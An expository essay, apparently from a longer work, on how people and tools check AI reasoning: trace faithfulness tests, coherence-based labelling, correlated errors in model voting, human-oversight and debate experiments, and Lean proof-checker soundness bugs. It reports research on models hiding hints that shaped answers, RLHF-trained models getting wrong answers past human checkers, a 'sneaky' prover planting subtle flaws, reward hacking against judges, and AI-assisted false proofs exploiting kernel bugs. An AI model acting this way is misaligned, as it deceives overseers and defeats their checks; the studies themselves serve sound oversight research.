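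A logic solver can also supply the feedback. GPT-4o-mini's average accuracy over eight sets of problems rose from 70.7% to 78.5% when LogicTrack sent it back to redo weak steps. Hu and colleagues then used about 6,000 traces containing such corrections to train models to backtrack by themselves.

Several readings by the same model can find errors that one reading misses. On the olympiad solutions, three copies of the open model gpt-oss-120b read each solution separately and then discussed their objections, which raised the score by 13 points over the best single copy. Accepting only objections shared by a majority worked badly because the copies seldom picked out exactly the same step. Across the groups of models that Wang, Singh and colleagues tested, most of the benefit came from pooling every objection. A specific objection from one reader can be worth investigating even if the others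 found nothing.

### Testing whether traces are faithful

Even a trace that passes every check may not state the considerations that produced the answer. In *ReFIne*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2025) gave small Qwen3 models the same problems twice. The second time, they added that an authoritative professor had indicated a particular answer, which was always correct. They then counted how often the trace mentioned this hint in cases where a wrong answer became right.

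Models with ordinary training mentioned the hint in 48% to 89% of these cases, depending on the model's size and the set of problems. Versions trained to list the facts they would rely on before reasoning mentioned it in 73% to 98%. Training can therefore make traces more likely to mention what influenced them. The measure is imperfect, since some answers would have been correct on a second attempt anyway, and a trace can list the hint as a fact without revealing that the answer depended on it.

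Revalor, Rehman and Pal (2026), in *Can We Trust LLM's Logic?*, measure faithfulness as part of a framework that compares whole graphs. For each question, a model writes 20 traces of three to six steps, stating which earlier steps each one depends on. GPT-4o breaks the steps into simple facts, and a program turns each trace into a graph. The distance between two graphs reflects how much editing would turn one into the other and how far apart their conclusions are in meaning. If μ is the average distance between the 20 graphs, then:

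coherence score = 1 / (1 + μ)

To test faithfulness, the researchers gave a model its own trace one fact at a time. If the model settled on its answer before it had seen the later facts, they counted the trace as less faithful, because those facts seemed to make no difference. They tested three models on five sets of questions, and in 14 of the 15 combinations, higher coherence scores went with lower faithfulness. They suggest that models, especially small ones, often repeat a single flawed shortcut.

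This result counts against treating similar traces as a sign of good reasoning. But the faithfulness test can also give a low score to an argument with redundant support, because a reader can reach its conclusion early. Avigad counts redundancy among the things that make proofs reliable, so a low score doesn't always indicate a fault.

The framework can also choose an answer by using the conclusion of the most typical of the 20 traces instead of taking a majority vote. This lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on medical questions by nine percentage points, but a larger DeepSeek R1 model did at least as well as it had with majority voting. Revalor and colleagues then audited questions that only one of the two methods had answered correctly. On average, they classed 79.5% of the typical trace's successes as faithful, compared with 57.6% of the majority vote's. In this audit, "faithful" meant that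 the reasoning was logically sound, not that it revealed what produced the answer. The standards also differed between the two methods, since a majority-vote answer counted as faithful only if most of the traces behind it were sound.

To test robustness, the researchers showed each model its most typical trace and forbade it to reuse any of the steps or the conclusion. On common-sense questions, accuracy usually stayed the same, but measured faithfulness fell in 43% of cases for Llama, 55% for the mid-sized model Phi-4 and 15% for DeepSeek R1. The models could often keep a right answer while giving a different argument for it, which is some reason to doubt that the original argument produced the answer. The effects were weaker in the most capable of the three models, and the traces were very short, so the results may not carry over to long traces by stronger models.

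### Sound but unfaithful

Someone who has checked every leaf and step of a derivation can accept its conclusion, even if the model took the answer from a hint and never mentioned it. But this check doesn't establish that the model's next answer will be right. Suppose a model can solve 60% of a certain kind of problem unaided but adopts any hint it receives. If every problem comes with a correct hint, the model gets them all right, and it may write a sound derivation each time, because working towards a known answer is often easier. A reader who checks 20 of these derivations and finds no errors could easily conclude that the model almost always solves such problems. Yet it would be right only 60% of the time without hints and never with wrong ones, when it might write equally fluent derivations that each contained a bad step.

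Faithful traces would have mentioned the hints. The reader would then have known to look for a hint in the next problem and ask who had supplied it.

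## Experiments on agreement as a sign of truth

Checking a trace step by step is slow and requires a checker that can recognise a bad step. A reader could instead follow the coherentist rule and accept claims that fit together, or answers that several attempts reach.

*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (Camilo Chacón Sartori, March 2026) tests how far coherent explanations can be trusted. A language model worked on two engineering tasks. In each round, it looked at measurements, wrote a hypothesis about what was limiting performance, chose a change, and saw the result.

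In one task, the model had to make small programs run faster by adjusting the compiler. It had only indirect evidence, such as how often the processor failed to find data in its fast memory, or cache. In the other, it had to tune the training of a small image-recognition network and could see directly whether training was going well.

| Task | Changes that improved the result | Hypotheses that matched the measurements |
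|---|---|---|
| Speeding up programs | 72% | 41% |
| Tuning a network | 60% | 90% |

The model changed one program to reduce cache misses. The program ran up to 1.3% faster, but the miss rate stayed at about 22.2%, so the improvement must have had another cause. In the tuning task, the model correctly diagnosed that a new training method had made training unstable, but after it applied its fix, the network's error score rose from 0.77 to 1.17.

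Chacón Sartori assumed that the required answer format guaranteed coherence and didn't measure it, so the experiment can't show whether more coherent explanations are more often right. A hypothesis counted as matching if the measurement it named changed as predicted, which can happen by luck. An appendix also lists much lower success rates for the model's changes, between 20% and 33%, with no explanation of the difference from 72%.

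Chacón Sartori argues that coherentism can't account for the failures in the first task, and that foundationalism can't account for those in the second. The first task shows that a text can be coherent and still wrong. But BonJour's coherentism also required beliefs to fit new observations. Once a measurement shows that the miss rate hasn't changed, "the program is faster because cache misses fell" no longer fits the evidence, so a coherentist can reject it too.

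The objection to foundationalism is weaker because foundationalism is a theory of when beliefs are justified, not of whether acting on them will succeed. Good evidence that training is unstable may be poor evidence that a particular remedy will fix it.

### Sorting claims by how well they fit

Huntsman (2025), in *Automatic coherence-driven inference on arguments*, turns the coherentist rule into a calculation. A language model extracts the main claims from a text and rates related pairs from −1 (inconsistent) to 1 (consistent). An algorithm then finds the best way to divide the claims into an accepted set and a rejected set, using this score:

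coherence = −(sum of the ratings of all pairs that the division separates)

Separating two claims that conflict raises the score, and separating two that fit together lowers it. Take four claims about the bridge:

- R: Both sensor readings are higher than last year.
- M: The girder is losing stiffness.
- H: The girder is sound, and a hot week raised the readings.
- I: The girder has a long crack, according to the inspection record.

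Suppose the model rates the pair R and M at 1, R and H at 0.5, M and H at −1, M and I at 0.5, and H and I at −0.5. It gives R and I no rating, which counts as 0. The four claims can be divided in eight ways, including one that leaves them all together.

| One side | Other side | Ratings separated | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | R, M, I | 0.5 − 1 − 0.5 | 1 |
| R, H | M, I | 1 − 1 − 0.5 | 0.5 |
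| I | R, M, H | 0.5 − 0.5 | 0 |
| R, M | H, I | 0.5 − 1 + 0.5 | 0 |
| None | R, M, H, I | None | 0 |
| M | R, H, I | 1 − 1 + 0.5 | −0.5 |
| R | M, H, I | 1 + 0.5 | −1.5 |
| R, I | M, H | 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 | −1.5 |

The best division puts H, the hot week, on one side and R, M and I on the other. The score is the same whichever side the reader accepts, so accepting only H is as coherent as rejecting only H. Huntsman breaks the tie by giving priority to a claim with independent support. If the engineer has tested the sensors and accepts R, she also accepts M and I. The method therefore needs a leaf that someone has grounds to trust, as a foundationalist would expect.

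Even then, it accepts the inspection record whether an inspector or a model wrote that record. If a model invented the crack and the week really was hot, the correct division is the second-best one, which accepts R and H.

Huntsman tried the method on several well-known arguments, including the Melian Dialogue, an ancient Greek account of Athens demanding that the island of Melos surrender. The best division of its 12 claims matched the two speakers except for one claim on each side. In an example about the war in Ukraine, the tie-breaker was the only one of six claims that he didn't consider speculative. These examples suggest that the method can find where an argument divides, but they don't measure how often the accepted side is true.

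### Training on labels that fit together

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, used coherence to produce training data without human answers. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), labels a set of statements as true or false. It scores the labels like this:

score = α × (sum of the log probabilities of each label, given all the others) − (number of contradictions)

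The language model supplies the probabilities, and α sets how much they count. The search works as follows:

1. Label a few statements at random, usually eight.
2. Pick another statement and give it the label that the model finds most likely, given the existing labels.
3. Fix any contradictions, such as two different answers to the same sum both being labelled true.
4. Keep the change if it raises the score. If it doesn't, keep it only sometimes, and less often as the search goes on.
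5. Repeat from stage 2, then train the model on the finished labels.

| Task | Accuracy after training on ICM labels | Accuracy after training on other labels |
|---|---|---|
| Judging solutions to school maths problems | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) |
| Judging answers that may repeat common misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 68.0% | 65.5% (crowd workers' labels) |

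Coherent labels were thus nearly as useful as correct ones, and more useful than crowd workers' labels. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues later investigated why, and found that a few examples with random labels closed 53% to 93% of the gap between a model's unaided accuracy and its accuracy with many correctly labelled examples. Random labels contain no information about which statements are true, so the examples probably helped by making the task clear. The model must already have learned much of what it needed to know from human text.

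Shrivastava and colleagues also found a flaw in the test on common misconceptions. ICM's consistency rule relied on the correct labels, because it grouped together answers that were all true or all false. If the model recognised one answer as false, it could infer that the rest of the group were false too. When they tried to reproduce ICM on the task of choosing replies, the labels reached about 75% accuracy and then fell to about 46%, which is worse than guessing.

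*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) shows that the score only approximates a measure of how coherent the labels are as a whole. For example, if two claims must be either both true or both false, each label predicts the other perfectly, so the pair gets the highest possible score even if there is only a 50% chance that both labels are right.

ICM also fails when the intended concept is not salient to the model. Wen and colleagues tested it on pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, and it did no better than guessing.

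A more worrying case is when another concept is more salient to the model than truth. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, using methods that need less compute than ICM. When they asked for the factual accuracy of political statements, nearly all the methods produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. In a maths test, adding a note that a character agreed with a randomly chosen solution lowered most methods' accuracy by more than ten percentage points.

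The political labels are a practical example of the alternative-systems objection to coherentism, because sorting statements by political leaning can be as coherent as sorting them by truth. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures may go unnoticed, since people would use these methods where they have no correct labels to check against.

### Answers that nobody can check yet

Anyone can check a forecast about next year against the forecaster's other forecasts without waiting for the outcome. Suppose a model gives a 70% chance that the council will close the bridge next year and, when asked separately, a 50% chance that it won't. The two figures should add up to 100%, so at least one must be wrong by ten percentage points or more, though the check doesn't show which. Someone who paid 70p for a bet that returns £1 if the council closes the bridge, and 50p for one that returns £1 if it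 doesn't, would lose 20p either way.

Passing the check proves much less. A model always passes if it answers 50% to every such question, or if it gives 90% to each event that will not happen and 10% to its opposite. Further checks can help, such as checking that closure within five years is rated at least as likely as closure within one, but a complete set of consistent forecasts can still be badly wrong.

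The same problem affects contrast-consistent search, an older method than ICM. It looks for a pattern in a model's internal activity that gives a statement and its denial opposite scores. The scores remain consistent if "true" and "false" swap places, so Canavan and colleagues used the correct labels to decide which side meant "true". Wen and colleagues also counted whichever assignment did better, and even then the method scored only 63% on common misconceptions. Someone without correct labels would need other evidence to choose between the two assignments.

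### Voting among repeated answers

Separate answers that agree might seem better evidence than one consistent set. The simplest method, called self-consistency, is to ask one model the same question many times and take the most common answer.

Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions and is right 60% of the time on half of them and 40% of the time on the other half. If it makes 101 independent attempts at each question, the majority answer is right on about 98% of the easier questions and 2% of the harder ones. Overall accuracy is still 50%, the same as for a single attempt, because voting only strengthens the model's existing tendency on each question.

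In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) measured this effect with 28 models that judged facts, maths solutions, code and common misconceptions. They estimated the correlation between errors on a scale where 0 means independence and 1 means that equally accurate judges fail on the same cases. The median correlation between repeated attempts by one model was 1.00, and a vote of three gave almost no improvement. Voting should help more when a question has many possible wrong answers and the model's mistakes are scattered among them, as in Lewis's example of witnesses naming suspects.

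Different models gave more independent answers, but the correlation between open-weight models from different families was still about 0.6. Li and Hai also calculate the error that remains however many judges vote:

remaining error = Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ)

Here p is each judge's accuracy, ρ is the correlation, and Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below z. The formula assumes all judges are equally accurate and equally correlated. If accuracy is 80% and the correlation is 0.6, one judge is wrong 20% of the time, and an unlimited number of judges would still be wrong about 14% of the time.

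### How far different models share errors

*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) argues that a majority vote across models can work better than a process reward model, provided the models' errors are independent enough. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

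Shared errors are common in other subjects too. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked at multiple-choice questions that two models had both got wrong. On one public leaderboard, the two models gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. On another, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when the models came from different companies.

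Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, express the loss as an effective number of judges. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, then:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

They asked models which of two replies was better. The table gives results for 400 pairs.

| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number | Accuracy of majority |
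|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six leading models and the five small ones | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three leading models came from different companies, but together they provided little more independent evidence than one judge. Adding weaker models made the errors more varied but did not produce the most accurate vote. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, the vote of the three leading models was right 68% of the time, slightly below their average individual accuracy of 71%.

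Models' answers also make it hard to tell which models will fail independently. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared 38 models on ten tests. After allowing for chance, pairs whose ordinary answers differed most in meaning shared wrong answers about as often as the most similar pairs. A measure of differences in the order of characters in their text predicted shared errors better. Excess agreement on wrong answers was about half as high among the pairs that differed most on this measure.

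These measurements may still understate the problem for a particular report, because even models with independent weaknesses would all rely on the same inspection record when reading the bridge report.

Faulty tests can make correct agreement look like shared error. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models missed the same 160 questions in a test of more than 12,000. On one question they all chose the same "wrong" answer, and on six others 36 of them did. At least some of this agreement arose because the test was flawed.

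Such flaws matter most when the models are accurate. Suppose 3% of a test's answers are wrong, and each model independently makes a mistake on 5% of its yes-or-no questions. The models' apparent errors would then have a correlation of about 0.33, even though their real errors were uncorrelated. Measuring how reliable a vote is therefore requires questions whose answers people have checked carefully.

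## Experiments with people who can check only part of an argument

A person usually decides whether to act on an argument, even when several models have checked it. Researchers have studied such decisions by giving people a question outside their expertise, a model's answer that may be wrong, and limited time to judge it.

### Questioning a model that is usually right

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people four two-choice questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. People first answered alone, then questioned a language model and answered again, taking about seven minutes per question. They knew the model was usually right but not always, and its own answer was right on three of each person's four questions.

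People's accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by always accepting the model's answer. On average, the conversation multiplied the odds they gave that answer by about 4.5 when it was right and by 2.2 when it was wrong. They could tell right answers from wrong ones to some extent, but questioning the model still tended to make them more confident in its mistakes.

In 72 cases, a person answered correctly although the model's answer was wrong. In 20 of them, the model had argued for the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, the person got it to contradict itself, or worked out the answer by combining its replies to different questions. A contradiction is good evidence of a mistake, but Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions won't work against a model that lies competently or is consistently mistaken.

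In an earlier, more encouraging experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues in 2022, people working with a model did better than either people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed its data and found that, on factual questions, people who had longer conversations with the model were right less often. They suspect that many participants answered when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's, a strategy that works only as long as people know things the model doesn't.

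### When checking makes people surer of a mistake

The people in that experiment had only seven minutes and couldn't look anything up. In a second experiment, Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 similar questions each over several weeks. For each question, the freelancers read an answer by GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half of them also received a list of points to check, which GPT-4 had written and ranked by importance.

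The list didn't help people answer the questions, since those who had it got 73% right and those who didn't got 74%. Specialists thought only about 40% of the suggested points were likely to help a non-expert's research. A model that has overlooked a problem may be bad at suggesting where to look for it. If the model that wrote the bridge report also wrote a list of checks for the council's engineer, the list might well include the gauge's calibration but leave out a call to the inspector.

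Participants' research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, and offering some of them a $15 bonus for each correct answer didn't prevent this. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people became more confident in the conclusion whenever they found support for any of the claims leading to it.

The engineer could easily make the same mistake, and feel more confident about the inspection record after confirming only that the strain gauge works.

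Ten other people researched the same questions without seeing any AI answer, and they were right 73% of the time. Two of them scored 88% and 90%, higher than all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, but another two scored 50% and 58%. A group of ten is too small to show that people do better without the model's answer, but the top scores show that 20 minutes of research was enough for some people to do much better than the model.

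### Hearing the case against

One way to counter this bias is to show people arguments for both answers. Half the people in the first experiment read such arguments before questioning the model. The conversation then multiplied their odds on the model's answer by about 2.9, compared with 5.0 for the others. They were also more often right when the model was wrong, though Recchia and colleagues hadn't planned that analysis. Overall, people who saw both sides scored 73% and the others 69%, and there was no clear difference in how much the two groups had improved.

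In a debate, each side can also reply to the other. The theory assumes that lies are harder to defend than to refute, and whether this is true depends on the judge as well as the debaters. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) summarise the earlier experiments in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debate helped judges when the debaters could read a text the judges couldn't see. The same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues found that when no information was hidden from AI judges, they didn't consistently do better with a debate than by answering directly.

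Two newer studies compare debate with a single AI adviser, using human judges who may start with false beliefs. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had 68 people judge claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views and half were sceptics. The debaters and advisers were copies of GPT-4o with relevant research to cite, and the judges could question them over three rounds. Carro and colleagues recruited 507 people for a set of experiments on little-known developments in science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Their debaters, copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each had three turns of up to 100 words, and each person judged one debate.

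| Experiment | Help that people received | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | One adviser, right half the time | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | One adviser, right half the time | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Debate improved people's judgement in both experiments, while a single adviser didn't. But among the COVID-19 sceptics, debate beat the single adviser by only 4.7 percentage points, which could be chance. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, the people who saw a debate were less than 50% accurate beforehand and only somewhat more accurate than a coin toss afterwards.

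Comparison with the single advisers also makes debate look better than it might in ordinary use. Each adviser argued for an answer the researchers had assigned, so a person who always accepted its answer would have scored 50%. A model consulted in practice chooses its own answer and is usually right more often than that. In 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which any such method helped people do better than consulting a modern model that chose its own side.

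Rahman and colleagues' data also show that a person's agreement with an adviser may be weak evidence that the adviser is right. Judges ended up agreeing with the adviser in 84% of sessions when it was right and in 63% when it was wrong. If right and wrong advisers are equally common, a judge's agreement raises the chance that the adviser is right from 50% to only 57%. Judges who started with the right answer kept it just 49% of the time after a wrong adviser argued against it.

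How sure people felt after a debate was a better guide. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, 61% of all judgements were right, compared with 74% of those made with confidence of at least 75 out of 100. When the researchers combined several people's judgements, weighting votes by confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debates to 65.3% afterwards. Discussing the debate in a group did not improve accuracy further. Confidence ratings still need to be checked against results, because Rahman and colleagues found that people were overconfident, especially when more than 80% sure.

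Handing the judging to another model, as a busy reader might, worked less reliably. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90% when judging the same kind of debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though this could be chance. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack. These models probably knew many of the facts already, which left little room for improvement.

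### Explanations and sources

Most models give one answer with an explanation, and no opponent challenges it. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a controlled experiment with 308 people that tested which features of an answer help people judge it. Adding an explanation made people rely more on the answer, whether it was right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contained inconsistencies.

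This fits what happened when people questioned a model at length. Contradictions helped some of them notice its mistakes. As models become more fluent, readers will get fewer such warnings.

Sources are more promising because they give readers something to examine outside the explanation. But a reader who looked up the bridge report's inspection record would be reassured even if a model had invented the record.

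### Wrong answers that pass people's checks

Training a model can also affect how easily people notice its mistakes. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the first model learns to write answers with high predicted ratings. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this training makes wrong answers more convincing.

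In one experiment, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each of a model's answers about long passages. Training the model barely changed how often it was right, but the share of its wrong answers that readers accepted rose from 41% to 65% with one reward and from 47% to 70% with another. In a second experiment, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each computer program, and they could write and run their own tests. The share of wrong programs they accepted rose by 18 percentage points after the model was trained.

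These results are now in doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the code and attribute many of the findings to major bugs, which made the training unrealistic and let the model earn rewards without doing the task properly. When they fixed the problems in one experiment and reran it, they found no evidence for the original claims. In *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, they add that their own evidence is "not comprehensive". The readers' and programmers' judgements were real, so the original experiments may still show that training can make wrong answers more convincing, but they are weak evidence that ordinary training does so.

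The bugs don't affect Wen and colleagues' findings about how people choose what to check. In a pilot study, the programmers wrote an average of 2.4 tests per program, all simple ones that avoided large numbers and complicated text. The researchers imitated this by rewarding the model for programs that passed the two easiest tests for each problem. The model then learned to write partly wrong programs that passed every test the evaluators thought of.

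Spot-checking is reliable only if the author can't predict where the checker will look. Training can adapt a model to the checks people usually make, even if the model doesn't know what a particular reader will do. Readers can be less predictable by choosing some steps to check at random and by testing awkward cases as well as easy ones.

### Rewarding solutions that a weaker checker can follow

Developers could instead reward models for work that is easy to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried this at OpenAI with school maths problems whose answers they knew. They trained a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier, in repeated rounds:

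1. The verifier learns to score solutions by how likely they are to be correct.
2. The prover receives problems and is told to be either helpful or sneaky.
3. In the helpful role, it earns rewards for correct solutions that the verifier finds convincing. In the sneaky role, it earns them for wrong solutions that the verifier finds convincing.
4. The researchers add the new solutions to the training examples and train a fresh verifier.

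The aim resembles that of an interactive proof, but no theorem guarantees that a trained verifier will reject a dishonest prover's solutions. Kirchner and colleagues could only measure how well their verifier resisted the attacks they tried. It became harder to fool over successive rounds of training.

People then had 45 seconds to judge whether a solution was correct. For comparison, they also judged solutions from a model trained only to get the right answer. As training went on, that model's solutions grew longer and eventually became almost unreadable, although the answers were still correct, and people judged them more slowly and less accurately. The helpful prover's solutions became easier to judge with each round. By the end, people could judge them as well as solutions from before the training, and far more of the later solutions were correct.

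The helpful prover still solved fewer problems than the model trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this shortfall the "legibility tax". They suggest that a model might avoid it by working out the answer in one text and writing a separate proof for the reader. That could make the proof easier to check, but the proof would no longer show how the model had found its answer.

The sneaky prover also improved. Its early solutions often contained several obvious mistakes, but later ones might contain a single subtle flaw, such as an equation that didn't match the wording of the problem. In a pilot study that Kirchner and colleagues describe as potentially flawed, people found the later solutions harder to judge.

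The method worked when the verifier's initial training used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth as much computing power as the prover's. It failed when the two models were the same size, and when the verifier was ten times smaller than the lower end of that range. It is unclear where a person would fall on this scale, so success with a small model doesn't guarantee that people can follow a much stronger prover.

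Carro and colleagues report that more recent research on training models through debate has had mixed results. In a 2026 experiment, debaters trained against a weaker AI judge became more accurate at maths but also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Kenton and colleagues found that year that debate training led to less reward hacking than ordinary training on an AI system's feedback. Reward hacking is when a model scores well without doing what its developers wanted.

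### From short tasks to long arguments

None of these experiments tested people on anything close to a machine-written argument of 10,000 steps, which would take about 28 hours to read at ten seconds a step. Recchia and colleagues' freelancers did about 16 hours of research in total, but divided it among 48 separate questions. Carro and colleagues note that their questions were hard because people lacked specialist knowledge, and didn't require many steps of reasoning. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether people can choose the right 300 steps to check, or keep track of how a mistake in one chapter affects another.

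Researchers also had to know the right answers to score people's judgements, so they used questions with settled answers. A council deciding whether to close a bridge can't look up the right answer. The researchers chose how often the models would be wrong, usually a quarter or half of the time. People may be less alert when mistakes are rare, and a model that is nearly always right gives them few chances to practise spotting its errors.

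The results could also understate how well some readers can check an argument. Most participants knew little about the subjects they judged, whereas the council's engineer knows about bridges and can test a gauge. But the models in most of these experiments were much weaker than today's, and a stronger model may make mistakes that even an engineer would miss.

### How much checking people do at work

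In a survey of 637 scientists, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, found that scientists say AI saves them nearly seven hours a week on average. Hall (2026), in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, reports that 44% of them said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown.

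Of the scientists who save time with AI, 89% spend more than a tenth of that time checking the output, and 46% spend more than a quarter. For someone who saves seven hours a week, a quarter is an hour and three quarters. The researchers relied on the scientists' own estimates of the time and recruited them through online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI.

In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. On average, the scientists asked ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise about a third of its responses. They did so more often when a request needed more scientific expertise. The messages show only what the scientists asked ChatGPT to do, so they may have checked other answers elsewhere.

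Claims are harder to check in some subjects than in others, and Codreanu told Hall that this affects how useful AI can be in each field. A computer can check a mathematical proof against formal rules, but someone checking a prediction about a protein has to make the protein in a laboratory and test it in a living system.

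## The record of proof checkers in use

Formal rules let a computer check proofs, but somebody still has to write the checker and the statement to be proved. A faulty checker can accept an invalid proof, but it seems far more common for a correct checker to confirm a statement that isn't the one its readers have in mind.

### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture concerns a procedure that halves a positive whole number if it is even, triples it and adds 1 if it is odd, and then repeats with the result. Starting from 6 gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually reaches 1, and Paulson notes that extensive testing has found no exception.

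The false proof that both Lean's official kernel and nanoda accepted was a supposed disproof of this conjecture. Ramana Kumar published it, with AI assistance, on 25 July 2026. The copy of nanoda that accepted it was a week old. Three days after publication, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the problem. According to de Moura, Lean's developers had a fix within an hour.

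The official kernel had omitted a check on one kind of complicated definition. Nanoda made that check but omitted a different one. Jeremy Chen had already reported nanoda's bug, and a corrected version was available about a week before Gopinathan's report, so anyone running the latest nanoda would have seen the proof fail. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen Chen's report. Breitner suggested that AI models had become good enough to find such bugs. An earlier case fits that explanation. Patrick Hulin had found another kernel bug with GPT-5.6 Sol, and a fix was released on 22 July (Lean Language Reference, *Lean 4.32.1*, 2026).

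De Moura concludes that checking with an independent kernel still works, since the false proof needed two different bugs in two programs. This is right about accidental errors. If each kernel misses one in a million and their bugs are unrelated, both will miss the same error about once in a trillion. But an author who searches for bugs is much more likely to get a false proof accepted. If each kernel has a 10% chance of containing a bug that such an author can find and use, and one proof can use both bugs, the author has a 1% chance of getting past both kernels. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) warns that the Collatz bug did allow a proof to combine bugs in this way.

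### The bug hunt

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI helped Lean's developers with the AI search that followed, using a system specialised in cybersecurity. Nanoda caught every mistake the search found, which is good evidence that the two kernels have mostly different bugs. It is weaker evidence that nanoda itself is reliable, because the search looked for mistakes in the official kernel.

The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists twelve changes to the kernel in the release of 10 August, including the fixes for the Hulin and Collatz bugs. Five of the changes fixed soundness bugs, which could have let the kernel accept a false proof. One fixed a possible soundness bug, two fixed lesser mistakes, and four added checks as a precaution. Two of the five soundness bugs could also have led someone who checked a submitted proof with Comparator to accept a false one, unless they also ran another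 kernel such as nanoda.

De Moura published a separate postmortem of the bug hunt on 24 August. According to de Moura, by October one command could recheck a Lean project with four additional kernels, including the two verified ones. The command also runs a version of the official kernel that stops if its memory is corrupted, whereas the ordinary version might give a wrong answer.

Other proof assistants have had soundness bugs too. Paulson mentions several in Rocq and a few in Isabelle, and recommends HOL Light or HOL4 to anyone who cares about soundness above all. Breitner says that people found very few in Lean for many years before a short spike in 2026. The spike could come from better searches finding old bugs rather than from kernels getting worse.

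Some faults lie outside the kernel. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that compiled Lean programs rely on, which kirancodes found while testing a formally verified compression program. In September 2026, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* showed Lean accepting a nonsensical proof because of a fault in how it handled text. Extra kernels help with such faults only if they don't rely on the same code.

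*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* announces a public bet that a more serious case will occur within a year. In the predicted case, someone posts an AI-written Lean proof of a significant result, the proof passes Comparator, and experienced Lean users discuss it for at least 48 hours before anyone finds the flaw. The flaw could be a bug in Lean or a subtle mistake in the statement.

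### True, false and empty versions of Fermat

Buzzard's two-line misstatement of Fermat's Last Theorem is false because it allows a, b and c to be 0. Lean still accepts it as a statement, because a statement only has to be well formed, not true. According to the Xena blog, the mistake becomes apparent when someone tries to prove the statement.

The table compares it with a correct version and two other ways of getting the theorem wrong.

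| What the statement says about aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ | Is it true? | What an attempt at a proof would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| No solution in whole numbers from 0 upwards, for n ≥ 3 | No | No proof exists, so the attempt fails |
| No solution in positive whole numbers, for n ≥ 3 | Yes | A very long proof succeeds |
| No solution in positive whole numbers, for n a multiple of 4 | Yes | A short proof succeeds, of a case Fermat himself could prove |
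| No solution in positive whole numbers, for n both at least 3 and below 3 | Yes | A one-line proof succeeds, because there is no such n |

Buzzard's misstatement is therefore fairly safe, provided the kernel is sound. The last two are more dangerous because a kernel would correctly accept their proofs, and only a person reading the statement would notice the problem.

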